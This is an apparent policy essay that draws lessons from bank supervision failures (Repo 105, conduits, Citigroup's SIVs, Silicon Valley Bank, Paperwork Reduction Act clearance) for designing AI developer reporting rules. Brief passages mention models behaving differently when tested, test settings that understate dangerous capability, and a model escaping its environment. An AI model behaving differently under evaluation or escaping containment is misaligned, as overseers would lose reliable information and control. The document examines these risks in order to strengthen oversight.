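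Outside auditors can check the basis for a firm's figures without using government staff. Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2020) studied rules in different countries that require auditors to report to bank supervisors. The rules reduced bad loans and other signs of risk, but they also reduced lending growth, lowered profits and raised audit fees. It matters whom the auditor has to tell. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about Repo 105, and Valukas found enough evidence for a plausible claim that Ernst & Young was negligent in not telling Lehman's audit committee. Ernst & Young stood by its audit.

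### Reported results from AI developers

AI developers have at least as much freedom over test scores as banks have over value-at-risk. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a test. If the developer gives it five independent attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the score rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). More reasoning time and better software tools can also raise a score without any change to the model.

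OpenAI's o3 shows several of these effects. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured the released version at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better tools, and noted that the two scores came from different sets of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 with less computing power, so its figures weren't false, but most people remembered the 25%.

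The same month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released for download later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta said it tries many custom versions and denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different tests and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

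*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and co-authors, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said its testing policy was open to every developer.

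These companies wanted high scores, but a developer may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. It could get one by allowing the model only one attempt or little time to reason, or by using a tester who gives up easily. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. To interpret a score, an official would need the exact model version, the test settings and the results of every run, including those the developer left out.

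Developers could window-dress some AI figures, as firms do with balance sheets. Ashby AI, the invented developer, has 40 staff who can copy its model weights. If it suspended access for 30 of them on the last day of a 91-day quarter, it could truthfully report 10 at quarter-end, although the daily average would be 39.7. Firms also make honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 review of its test transcripts missed a batch.

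Claims of legal compliance raise a further problem when the developer wrote the standard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. A bank in a similar dispute over a Call Report instruction would have to accept its supervisor's reading.

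### False statements and audits in AI law

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also bars large developers from misstating how well they follow their frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects honest errors but may also protect many reporting choices that favor the developer. Neither o3's mathematics score nor Llama 4's ranking would obviously count as a statement about catastrophic risk, though consumer-protection law might still apply.

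SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for any large developer under the law, since even a company just above the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, so a developer that did this in a report to the government under the proposed FRONTIER Act could be prosecuted even if the Act had no clause on false statements.

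The rules differ more on who checks the statements. Illinois has adopted outside audits and the July FRONTIER Act would introduce them, but California and New York do not require them. Under the EU code, developers should bring in independent evaluators for their most advanced models, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

An auditor who only reads a developer's records might confirm that the developer ran a test and recorded the score correctly. To find out whether the score made the model look better than it is, the auditor would have to choose some of the tests and run them on the model the developer actually uses.

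## Off-balance-sheet vehicles that bank forms missed before 2008

Lehman's repos took assets off its balance sheet for about a week at a time. Large commercial banks kept far more off theirs for years by setting up separate companies to hold the assets. By July 2007 these companies owed $1.3 trillion in short-term debt, most of it backed by banks' promises to pay if the companies couldn't. The Call Report had lines for some of those promises, so missing questions alone don't explain the failure.

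### How a conduit worked

A conduit is a company that a bank or other sponsor sets up to buy loans and securities with borrowed money. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) uses data from the rating agency Moody's on nearly all conduits. A typical conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off, such as mortgages or securities backed by other loans. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. This paper is debt that usually falls due within 30 days, and when one batch fell due, the conduit sold another to repay it.

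Money market funds want very safe investments, so the sponsor usually guaranteed the paper. About 61% of it had a liquidity guarantee, under which the bank would pay off maturing paper as long as the conduit's assets were not in default. The guarantee did not cover default, but investors could get out at full price long before the assets met the contracts' definition of it. The paper fell due within weeks, while the contracts defined default by slower events, such as a downgrade below investment grade.

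Suppose a conduit holds $10 billion of four-year assets and its commercial paper falls due evenly over 30 days. It has to sell about $333 million of new paper every day. If buyers disappear, the bank must pay off the old paper and take over the assets, putting in the full $10 billion over 30 days. If the assets are then worth only $9.2 billion, the bank bears the whole $800 million loss because the investors have been repaid in full.

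A structured investment vehicle (SIV) worked in much the same way but also issued longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed, so its sponsor had less legal duty to rescue it.

Investors stopped buying conduit paper on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. By December, outstanding paper had fallen to $833 billion.

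Investors got all their money back on 97.5% of the conduits' commercial paper, and no investor with a liquidity guarantee lost anything. The conduits' total losses are not public, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. On that assumption, the sponsors, mostly commercial banks, lost $68 billion to $204 billion, and outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. The totals are guesses, but the uneven split between sponsors and investors is reliable because it depends mainly on which investors were repaid. State Street, one of the banks, announced a pre-tax loss on its conduits equal to about 23% of their assets.

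### The capital saving

A bank needed much less capital to guarantee a conduit's paper than to own the same assets. The basic requirement was 8% of a loan's value. Before 2004, US banks needed no capital at all for a liquidity line of a year or less. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) set out a new rule that treated a tenth of such a line as if it were a loan. For $10 billion of ordinary loans, the two requirements were:

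held by the bank: 0.08 × $10 billion = $800 million

held by a conduit with a short-term liquidity line: 0.08 × 0.10 × $10 billion = $80 million

A 5% loss on the assets would be $500 million, well within the $800 million requirement but far more than the $80 million one. For securities with the top credit rating, the rules counted only a fifth of the value, so the requirements were $160 million and $16 million. Sponsors often also guaranteed 5% to 10% of a conduit's assets outright, and that part needed full capital. With a 10% guarantee, the total for ordinary loans would be $152 million, still less than a fifth of $800 million.

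Acharya and colleagues found good evidence that banks set up conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. Banks with less equity relative to their assets had more conduit paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not have more paper with credit guarantees, which protected investors just as well but required full capital. A bank that simply wanted to invest more would have had little reason to prefer liquidity guarantees.

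Enron had used similar companies to hide its debts. After it collapsed, the US accounting standard-setter nearly closed the gap by telling sponsors to put many conduits on their own balance sheets. The 2004 capital rule let banks leave those assets out of their risk-based capital calculations, but the assets still counted toward the leverage ratio, a simpler test that compares capital with total assets. Banks got around that by selling outside investors an "expected loss note", which absorbed the small loss that past default rates predicted. This was enough to keep the conduit off the balance sheet, although the bank would still bear any unusually large loss. One industry estimate put the notes at 0.1% of conduit assets, so a $10 million note could remove $10 billion of assets from a bank's balance sheet.

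### What the Call Report asked

The Call Report's balance sheet follows the accounting rules, so selling an expected loss note removed a conduit from it too. But another part of the report, Schedule RC-S, covered conduits directly. The table shows what the March 2007 form (FFIEC, 2007) collected about an off-balance-sheet conduit.

| Fact about the conduit | On the form? |
|---|---|
| Bank's unused commitments to provide liquidity | Yes, with separate totals for its own group's conduits and for other sponsors' |
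| Bank's credit enhancements, such as outright guarantees | Yes, split the same way |
| What the conduit owned | No |
| When its paper fell due | No |
| Help the bank might give without a contract | No |

FFIEC's *Schedule RC-S* (2002) already refers to the form's lines on credit enhancements. The instructions in FFIEC's *Schedule RC-S* (2008) told banks to report their commitments whether or not the conduit was on their balance sheet, which made the question well designed.

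The most serious omission was the maturity of the conduit's paper. The form made a bank sort its own loans into six bands by when they would mature or reprice, from three months or less to over 15 years, but had nothing similar for the debt it was guaranteeing. An analyst could not tell a conduit that had to find new lenders every morning from one with months to spare. (The FFIEC reports later gained a separate schedule, RC-V, for "variable interest entities", the accounting category that includes many conduits.)

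Other lines were accurate but made the risk look small. The instructions said that a liquidity line should generally not count as a credit enhancement, because the bank would be repaid from later payments on the assets. A bank that gave a $10 billion conduit a liquidity line for the full amount and an outright guarantee of 5% would correctly report $500 million of credit exposure and list the line separately as liquidity. A reader who trusted the labels would think the bank could lose at most $500 million, when it could lose far more. The capital schedule was no better, since its line for unused commitments named only those with an original maturity of more than a year.

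Still, anyone could have ignored the labels and compared the commitments with the bank's capital. Acharya and colleagues did a similar calculation for whole banking groups using Moody's data. In January 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding, slightly more than the group's $90.9 billion of core capital. The conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had paper outstanding worth more than twice its core capital.

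Hardly anyone seems to have acted on such comparisons. Mortgage defaults rose throughout the first half of 2007, yet shares in banks with large conduits did no worse than others between January and July. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equaled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits. This is only indirect evidence about the Call Report, since the sample includes European banks and share prices depend on much else. Supervisors' early-warning models, which relied on past failures, probably couldn't have helped either.

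### Citigroup's vehicles

On September 11, 2007, an internal memo at Citi (2007) told senior managers that they would probably have to decide within days whether to rescue the company's structured investment vehicles (SIVs). The seven SIVs had about $85 billion of senior debt and $5.7 billion of customers' capital, which a fall of about 6% in the value of their assets would have wiped out. The memo presented a rescue as optional, since Citi could instead let the SIVs wind down in the market.

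Citigroup had provided its SIVs with $7.6 billion in funding by October 31, according to Shvartsman's *Citigroup Gave Its SIVs $7.6 Bln*. *Citi takes $49bn SIV debt onto balance sheet* reported that in December the bank took over the SIVs' remaining $49 billion of assets, down from $87 billion before they began selling. Citigroup said it wanted to support the credit ratings of the SIVs' senior debt.

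A line on the Call Report for subprime mortgages, the riskiest common kind, wouldn't have given much warning about these SIVs. National Mortgage News' *Citi to Support Own SIVs* reports that Citigroup put the SIVs' subprime exposure at $51 million, about 0.1% of the assets it took over. The SIVs got into trouble because they could no longer borrow, and the Call Report did not show when their debts fell due.

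Citigroup's liquidity puts involved much worse assets. The company was one of the largest makers of collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which bought slices of mortgage securities and issued new slices. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the official US report on the crisis, explains that banks kept many of the supposedly safest slices or sold them to commercial paper programs. Much like a conduit's liquidity guarantee, a liquidity put gave buyers of this paper the right to sell it back to the bank at full price.

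On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that its subprime exposure was $13 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) later wrote to the company's lawyers to ask why Citigroup's board had seen a figure of $55 billion. The larger figure also included $16 billion of the safest CDO slices, which Citigroup held directly, and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar promises to buy assets later, which made up about half of the total (the parts add up to $56 billion because of rounding).

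An examiner who read the board's documents could have seen the higher figure while investors had only the lower one. But the market for this paper had collapsed by October, so the information would mainly have helped manage the damage.

### What examiners knew

US supervisors understood the danger years before the crisis. In explaining the 2004 rule, they acknowledged that liquidity lines expose a bank to credit risk and that a conduit might require the bank to buy assets at the first sign of trouble. The rule affected only about 18 banking organizations, few enough for examiners to question each one in detail.

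The agencies first proposed counting 20% of a short-term line as a loan. Seven commenters said this was too high because banks had lost so little on such lines. The agencies then halved it to 10%, partly because "recent examination experience" suggested that this was closer to the amount of capital that banks were setting aside internally. American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* notes that some people saw even the original proposal as a relief package for the conduit industry, because it let banks ignore the assets that accountants were putting back on the banks' balance sheets.

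Examiners did use their access, and it made the rule weaker. They learned what banks believed about the risk, but those beliefs came from a period when investors had nearly always renewed their commercial paper. Examiners would have done better to ask how much cash a bank would need if nobody renewed for a month. They had the authority to ask, and the answer would have required only simple arithmetic.

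The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors were similarly deferential about CDOs. They recognized that these products could concentrate risk but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. When they later warned banks about complex financial products, their guidance left out mortgage-backed securities.

Access also had legal limits. The OCC's (2010) account of Citigroup's supervision shows that almost every major part of the company had a different supervisor. The OCC supervised the national bank, Citibank, which held 49.5% of the group's assets in 2006. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the main US securities firm, and the British regulator supervised the one in London. If the securities firm built a CDO and the bank guaranteed the CDO's paper, none of these supervisors had jurisdiction over both halves of the deal. The Federal Reserve oversaw the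 parent company but shared responsibility with the other supervisors.

Examiners could have asked Citigroup's managers in 2006 whether they would let an SIV fail. If the managers hadn't decided, which no form could have fixed, examiners could have pressed them to decide and asked how they would pay for a rescue.

### The rule in Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for a conduit's assets as for their own, and Acharya and colleagues found that banks there sponsored no conduits. A rough calculation helps explain why. Two banks that disclosed their conduit income earned about 0.1% a year, or $10 million on $10 billion of assets. If capital costs a bank 5% a year more than borrowing, holding $800 million of it against those assets costs an extra $40 million. Under the full requirement, the conduit would therefore lose about $30 million a year.

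Elsewhere in Europe, new accounting standards made banks put conduits on their published balance sheets, but most regulators did not raise capital requirements to match. Banks there kept sponsoring conduits, and seven of the ten largest sponsors in January 2007 were European. This suggests that better reporting would not have stopped US banks either unless supervisors had used it to demand more capital. Two countries are a small sample, though. Spain's rule also did nothing about ordinary lending, and many Spanish banks later got into serious trouble through property loans on their own books.

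### When risk crosses a legal boundary

A balance sheet covers what a firm owns or controls under the accounting rules. Conduit losses still reached banks through contracts, and Citigroup brought the SIVs' assets onto its balance sheet largely by choice. AI rules that cover only a developer's own models could miss risks in the same way, and rules that apply only from public release could also miss internal deployment.

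Suppose a developer called Ashby AI moves its riskiest experiments to a separate research company called Dogwood. Ashby owns a small stake in Dogwood and supplies its chips, several engineers and a copy of Ashby's model weights. A reporting rule that covers affiliates might not cover Dogwood, because Ashby doesn't control it. Ashby could then truthfully fill in a form about its own models without mentioning the experiments. But if a Dogwood model escaped onto the network the two companies share, Ashby's systems would be among the first at risk.

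A better question, modeled on Schedule RC-S, would cover the weights, computing power and network access Ashby provides to any other organization, regardless of who owns it. Ashby should also report how quickly it could cut off that access, because the bank form recorded the size of each promise but not how soon the bank might have to keep it.

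## Silicon Valley Bank: warning signs reported but not acted on

Before 2008, banks did not have to state in the Call Report when a conduit's debts fell due. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), by contrast, had to report most of the figures an outsider needed to see that it was in trouble, and federal examiners had found many of its weaknesses. It still failed on March 10, 2023. The inspector general's report, which beSpacific quotes, put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

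### What the filings showed

SVB's main customers were start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. When investors poured money into start-ups in 2020 and 2021, much of it ended up at SVB. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that deposits doubled from $62 billion to $124 billion in the year to March 2021. SVB Financial Group's filings show that they reached $146 billion in June, $171 billion in September and $189 billion in December.

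According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review, the group's assets grew 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, while those of the whole industry grew 29%. At the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% for large banks.

SVB made relatively few loans and put most of the money into long-term bonds, mainly government-backed mortgage securities. These were very unlikely to default, but a bond that pays 1.5% loses value when new bonds pay 4%. If a bank labels a bond "held to maturity", it keeps the bond on its balance sheet at cost. The Boston Fed's *Signs of SVB's failure likely hidden by obscure 'HTM' accounting designation* (2023) explains that the bank doesn't have to subtract the fall in market value from its capital. But the Call Report lists cost and market value in adjacent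 columns, so anyone can work out the loss.

The table does this with the group's public filings, in billions of dollars.

| End of | Deposits | Held-to-maturity bonds at cost | Unrealized loss on them | Equity | Equity minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 189 | 98.2 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| March 2022 | 198 | 98.7 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| June 2022 | 188 | 95.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
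| September 2022 | 177 | 93.3 | 15.9 | 15.5 | −0.4 |
| December 2022 | 173 | 91.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 0.8 |

By September 2022 the loss was larger than all of the group's equity. Its official capital ratio still looked healthy at 12%, two percentage points better than the average large bank. That ratio rested on about $13.7 billion of capital, and it also left out $2.5 billion of losses on bonds that SVB had labeled "available for sale". Subtracting both losses (before tax) gives

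13.7 − 15.2 − 2.5 = −$4.0 billion.

This calculation is a little unfair to SVB. The bonds would have paid in full at maturity, and higher rates made SVB's deposits more valuable, because it paid no interest on many of them and could invest new money at 4%. The form omitted this gain, which might have offset much of the loss, but only if the depositors stayed. So an analyst had to consider the losses and the uninsured deposits together, because the losses meant that SVB might be unable to repay everyone who left, and the lack of insurance gave customers a reason to leave before others did.

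Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru did a similar analysis for all US banks in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*. They combined Call Report data from early 2022 with the later fall in bond prices, and estimated that banks' assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their book value. About 10% of banks had larger unrecognized losses than SVB and about 10% had less capital, but only about 1% relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. A supervisor who ranked banks by losses alone would have put hundreds ahead of SVB. The paper came out just after SVB failed, when it was much easier to know which figures to combine, but the data had been available for most of a year.

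A few investors did notice, and bets against the group's shares began to rise in April 2022. The *Financial Times* wrote about its bond portfolio in February 2023. Yet on March 1, only one of the 24 analysts who covered the shares advised selling them.

SVB also made one warning harder to find. For a decade its annual report had included economic value of equity, an estimate of how a change in interest rates would affect the value of everything the bank owns and owes. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that SVB then left it out. SVB could not have dropped the measure quietly if reporting it had been compulsory.

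### The run of March 9 and 10

On Wednesday, March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. On Thursday, customers withdrew about $42 billion, or 24% of its year-end deposits. Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, SVB told supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw more than $100 billion more on Friday, which would have brought the two-day total to about 82% of year-end deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning, less than two days after the announcement.

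The bank closed on the 69th day of the quarter, 51 days before its next Call Report was due. Even a weekly report would have been too slow to show the run.

The run was also much faster than the one in SVB's own stress test, which assumed that a large part of any outflow would come after the first 30 days. In early 2023, examiners thought SVB had not justified this assumption. A check of what would happen if that money left sooner added at most $27 billion to the first month's outflow, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of its review. (SVBFG is the parent company.)

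SVB might have lasted longer if it had prepared to borrow from the Federal Reserve, though this might not have saved it from a run this large. The Fed lends to banks in need through its discount window, but a bank must first pledge collateral. SVB had pledged little, had never made a test transaction and couldn't quickly move its bonds to the Fed from the institutions that held them.

### What supervisors found, and when

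SVB had $116 billion in assets at the end of 2020, but in May 2021 the Federal Reserve still supervised it under its program for regional banks. The large-bank program started at $100 billion in average assets, and SVB's average had not yet reached that level. Using an average helps stop firms from manipulating their figures for a single date, but it also delays the response to a very fast-growing firm.

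In the regional program, one examiner typically covered interest-rate risk, the bond portfolio and sometimes liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash) in two to three weeks. A larger and more experienced team took over a few months after May 2021 and found fundamental problems when it first examined liquidity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors again rate management 2, or satisfactory, while liquidity has the top rating of 1 |
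| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity, two of them for immediate attention |
| May 2022 | It issues three more for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | It cuts the management and overall ratings to 3, but liquidity only to 2 |
| August and September 2022 | SVB's stress test shows it about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days |
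| October 2022 | SVB changes the test's assumptions, which reduces the 30-day cash need by about $13 billion |
| November 2022 | Supervisors find SVB's interest-rate model unreliable and plan to cut its market-risk rating to 3 |

The bank failed before supervisors sent the letter with that last downgrade. They knew about the October change in assumptions and planned to evaluate it in 2023.

SVB's interest-rate risk, measured by economic value of equity, had exceeded the bank's own limits for most of the period since September 2020. In April 2022 SVB began assuming that its deposits would stay longer, which brought the measure back toward the limit without removing any risk. Its managers paid more attention to the next year's interest income and worried that rates would fall. From March to July 2022 they removed the hedges that would have paid off as rates rose.

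Examiners had seen the limit breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They considered a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first.

Enforcement was slow too. San Francisco Fed staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct problems, in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed, the Government Accountability Office noted in its April 2023 preliminary review. By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

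### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the lighter rules of 2019 left SVB weaker. The April 2023 review estimated that under the older rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17% short in February 2023. Counting its available-for-sale losses in capital, as the older rules required, would also have cut its capital ratio from 12% to about 10.4%. But neither set of rules would have counted the much larger held-to-maturity losses. The review seems about right in concluding that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made SVB more resilient (quoted in RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

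An earlier stress test by the Federal Reserve probably wouldn't have helped. SVB was not due for its first one until 2024, and the main recession scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed short-term rates near zero. SVB's bonds would have done well in that kind of recession.

The Federal Reserve hired Starling, a consulting firm, to reexamine the failure. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the firm's first findings, as the Fed's Michelle Bowman presented them in September. Starling found that supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blames their delays on a long-standing culture in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. It rejects the idea that the 2019 rules caused the delays.

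The official reviews reach different conclusions about supervisory culture, and some of the people behind them had a stake in those conclusions. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, blamed a less assertive approach under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, but Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022. Bowman voted for the 2019 rules, and a letter to her that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published describes Starling as apparently having deep connections to Quarles. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders can't check its evidence. The Fed's inspector general had less at stake. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general did not blame Quarles's approach, and blamed the lighter rules only for the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

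The record shows that supervisors hesitated, whatever the cause. The new team was reluctant to lower a rating within seven months of the last one. When SVB had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, supervisors chose not to cite a violation because the bank was looking to hire one. This pattern is older than the 2019 rules. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the inspector general had found that examiners in earlier bank failures saw the risks but acted too late.

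Another explanation is that supervisors focused too much on process. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks* (2026), Bowman said in November that supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, none of which required SVB to shorten the maturities of its bonds. The findings support her. In November 2022, for example, supervisors told SVB that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable, but did not tell it to take less risk.

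However, a finding about process also led to one of the clearest warnings. In 2021 examiners criticized the assumptions in SVB's liquidity stress test, so SVB built a better test, which revealed the $18 billion shortfall. The Federal Reserve's review says it would have been appropriate for supervisors to order SVB to raise cash at that point, because SVB was apparently breaking a rule that required it to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days. Instead, supervisors and managers described the 30-day gap as an "operational shortfall", and supervisors still judged the bank's liquidity position adequate.

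The speed of the run explains why nobody could rescue SVB in March 2023, but supervisors had known about its weaknesses for months. Starling also commissioned an analysis of social media, which the 2023 review had suggested helped fuel the run. The analysis found that 96% of the relevant activity came after the failure was inevitable. That doesn't rule out a role for private messages and phone calls, which could spread word quickly among customers who shared the same investors.

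### Forms, access and the decision to act

Better forms could have made the danger harder to overlook. A line showing capital after all bond losses would have put the negative figure beside the 12% ratio. Other fields could have shown the share of deposits from one industry and the amount the bank could borrow by the next morning. If the regulator had required an interest-rate test and set its deposit assumptions, SVB could not have improved its result by changing them, as it did in April 2022.

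These fields would have helped investors and depositors more than the Federal Reserve, whose staff already had much of the information. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, presentations at its internal supervisory meetings in September and October 2022 covered unrealized losses and negative tangible common equity. Tangible common equity is roughly common shareholders' equity minus intangible assets.

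Supervisors already had wide legal access to SVB. They met its managers regularly, read its stress tests and knew when it changed its assumptions. Still, having more specialists earlier would have helped. If a team like the one that examined liquidity in late 2021 had examined SVB's bond holdings that year, supervisors could have acted while the losses were still small.

The unrealized loss on SVB's held-to-maturity bonds grew about elevenfold in the first half of 2022. Once the danger was obvious, an order to sell them would have used up most of the bank's equity. An order in March 2022 to keep the hedges would have cost the bank little, although they covered only a small part of the portfolio. Rosengren and Comati argue in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that supervisors should step in when a bank takes a risk, not when it suffers the loss. Early intervention is harder to defend to a profitable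 bank, because the supervisor must act on a forecast that may prove wrong.

Even with a new form or more access, supervisors would still have had to decide whether to act on the warning signs. In a second report, in March 2024, the GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating concerns were often unclear. It recommended clearer criteria and suggested that Congress consider requiring action on warning signs other than low capital.

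Suppose supervisors had to order a correction, or explain in writing why not, whenever more than half of a bank's deposits were uninsured and its equity minus bond losses fell below 4% of assets. SVB's ratio was 4.1% in March 2022 and 2.2% in June, so the June filings would have triggered the rule about seven months before the run. Such limits are easy to choose in hindsight, and any limit would sometimes force supervisors to explain why they had left a healthy bank alone, but writing the explanation would take much less work than another examination.

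The Federal Reserve has chosen a different remedy and now requires its examination teams to send supervision leaders a monthly report on every matter where they were unsure whether to act. The leaders will need clear authority to use these reports. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) describes Starling's second interim review, which found that supervisors had taken substantial action without fixing SVB's problems, and attributed this to the division of authority between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Three of the four people who had run supervision described the job's authority as executive, while the other described it as shared across the system.

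## How fast a mandatory form can be changed

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, an analyst could have drafted a useful new line for the Call Report in an afternoon, showing each bank's capital after all its bond losses. Adding it to the form would normally take months, because federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking many firms a new question. An examiner can ask one bank the same question immediately.

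The main reason for this difference is the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress reauthorized in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) traces the Act partly to a concern that people and businesses were spending too much time on federal forms.

### From draft to control number

The Office of Management and Budget's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens* (2020), the regulation that carries out the Act, sets out the steps.

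1. The agency drafts the form. An office independent of the staff who want the data reviews the need for it and estimates how many hours it will take to complete.
2. The agency publishes a notice and gives the public 60 days to comment.
3. It considers the comments and revises the form.
4. It sends the form to OMB and publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment to OMB.
5. OMB has 60 days to approve the form, require changes or reject it, but must wait for the 30 days of comment first.
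6. If OMB approves the form, it assigns a control number that lasts up to three years. The agency can't make a substantive change in that time without going back to OMB.

The wait is therefore at least 60 + 30 = 90 days, or 120 if OMB uses all its time, plus time for drafting and revision. If OMB misses its deadline, the agency can claim approval by default, but only for a year.

With a quarterly form, the first answers then take another 76 days on average to arrive, so even an agency that drafted and revised instantly would wait about 166 days in total.

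A form that skipped these steps has no valid control number, and the government can't penalize anyone for failing to answer it, according to ACUS's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure. OMB's regulation makes an exception for duties that a statute itself imposes, such as filing a tax return. If Congress required AI developers to report incidents, a missing control number wouldn't excuse a developer from reporting. But the developer could probably leave blank an extra field that the Commerce Department had added without approval.

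OMB won't approve a form that firms must file more than four times a year, or answer in less than 30 days, unless the agency shows that a law or another substantial need requires it. The 2024 Commerce proposal was exactly at both limits, since it required quarterly notices and gave firms 30 days to reply.

Unlike the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other independent agencies run by a board or commission can overrule OMB by majority vote. OMB lets the Federal Reserve approve most of its own forms, including new ones, though not changes to the Call Report. Even so, most of the Fed's latest FR Y-14 changes will have taken about two and a half years to get from proposal to first reporting date.

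### Emergency clearance

An agency can ask OMB for a faster decision if it needs the information before the normal process would end and the information is essential to its mission. It must also show that the normal process would probably harm the public or make the agency miss a legal deadline, or that something unanticipated has happened. OMB must then decide by a date the agency chooses.

The paperwork law, in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, limits such a collection to 180 days from the day OMB receives the request, which is long enough for about two quarterly filings. The 2020 edition of OMB's regulation still gave the limit as 90 days, although Congress had doubled it in 1996. The ordinary process can take 120 days even without drafting or revision, so the agency has to start it within about 60 days to keep the questions without a gap.

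An AI model breaking out of a test environment in a new way might well count as an unanticipated event. OMB would still have to agree, and officials would have to write a clear question while trying to understand what had happened.

### Why five companies can count as ten

The Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons within 12 months, and a company counts as a person. Khan estimates that there are only about five frontier AI labs, so an agency might expect to avoid the whole process.

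OMB's regulation mostly prevents this. It treats a reporting duty in any rule of general applicability as meeting the ten-person threshold, however few firms the rule covers, so the 2024 Commerce proposal needed clearance even though the bureau expected at most 15 companies to file. Similarly, in banking, the Federal Register's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) shows the FDIC seeking renewed approval for its part of the FFIEC 101, a capital report that only one of its banks filed.

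OMB also presumes that a questionnaire sent to all or a substantial majority of an industry reaches at least ten persons. An agency that sent questions to all five labs without a formal rule might try to rebut this presumption by pointing out that there are only five. But a separately incorporated subsidiary also counts if the lab will probably pass the questions on to it, so five labs with two such subsidiaries each would count as 15 persons. A lab that objected to the questions would therefore have a decent argument for not answering.

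Sending the questions to only two of the labs would be safer, but the agency would then have little basis for comparison, and both labs could complain that it had singled them out.

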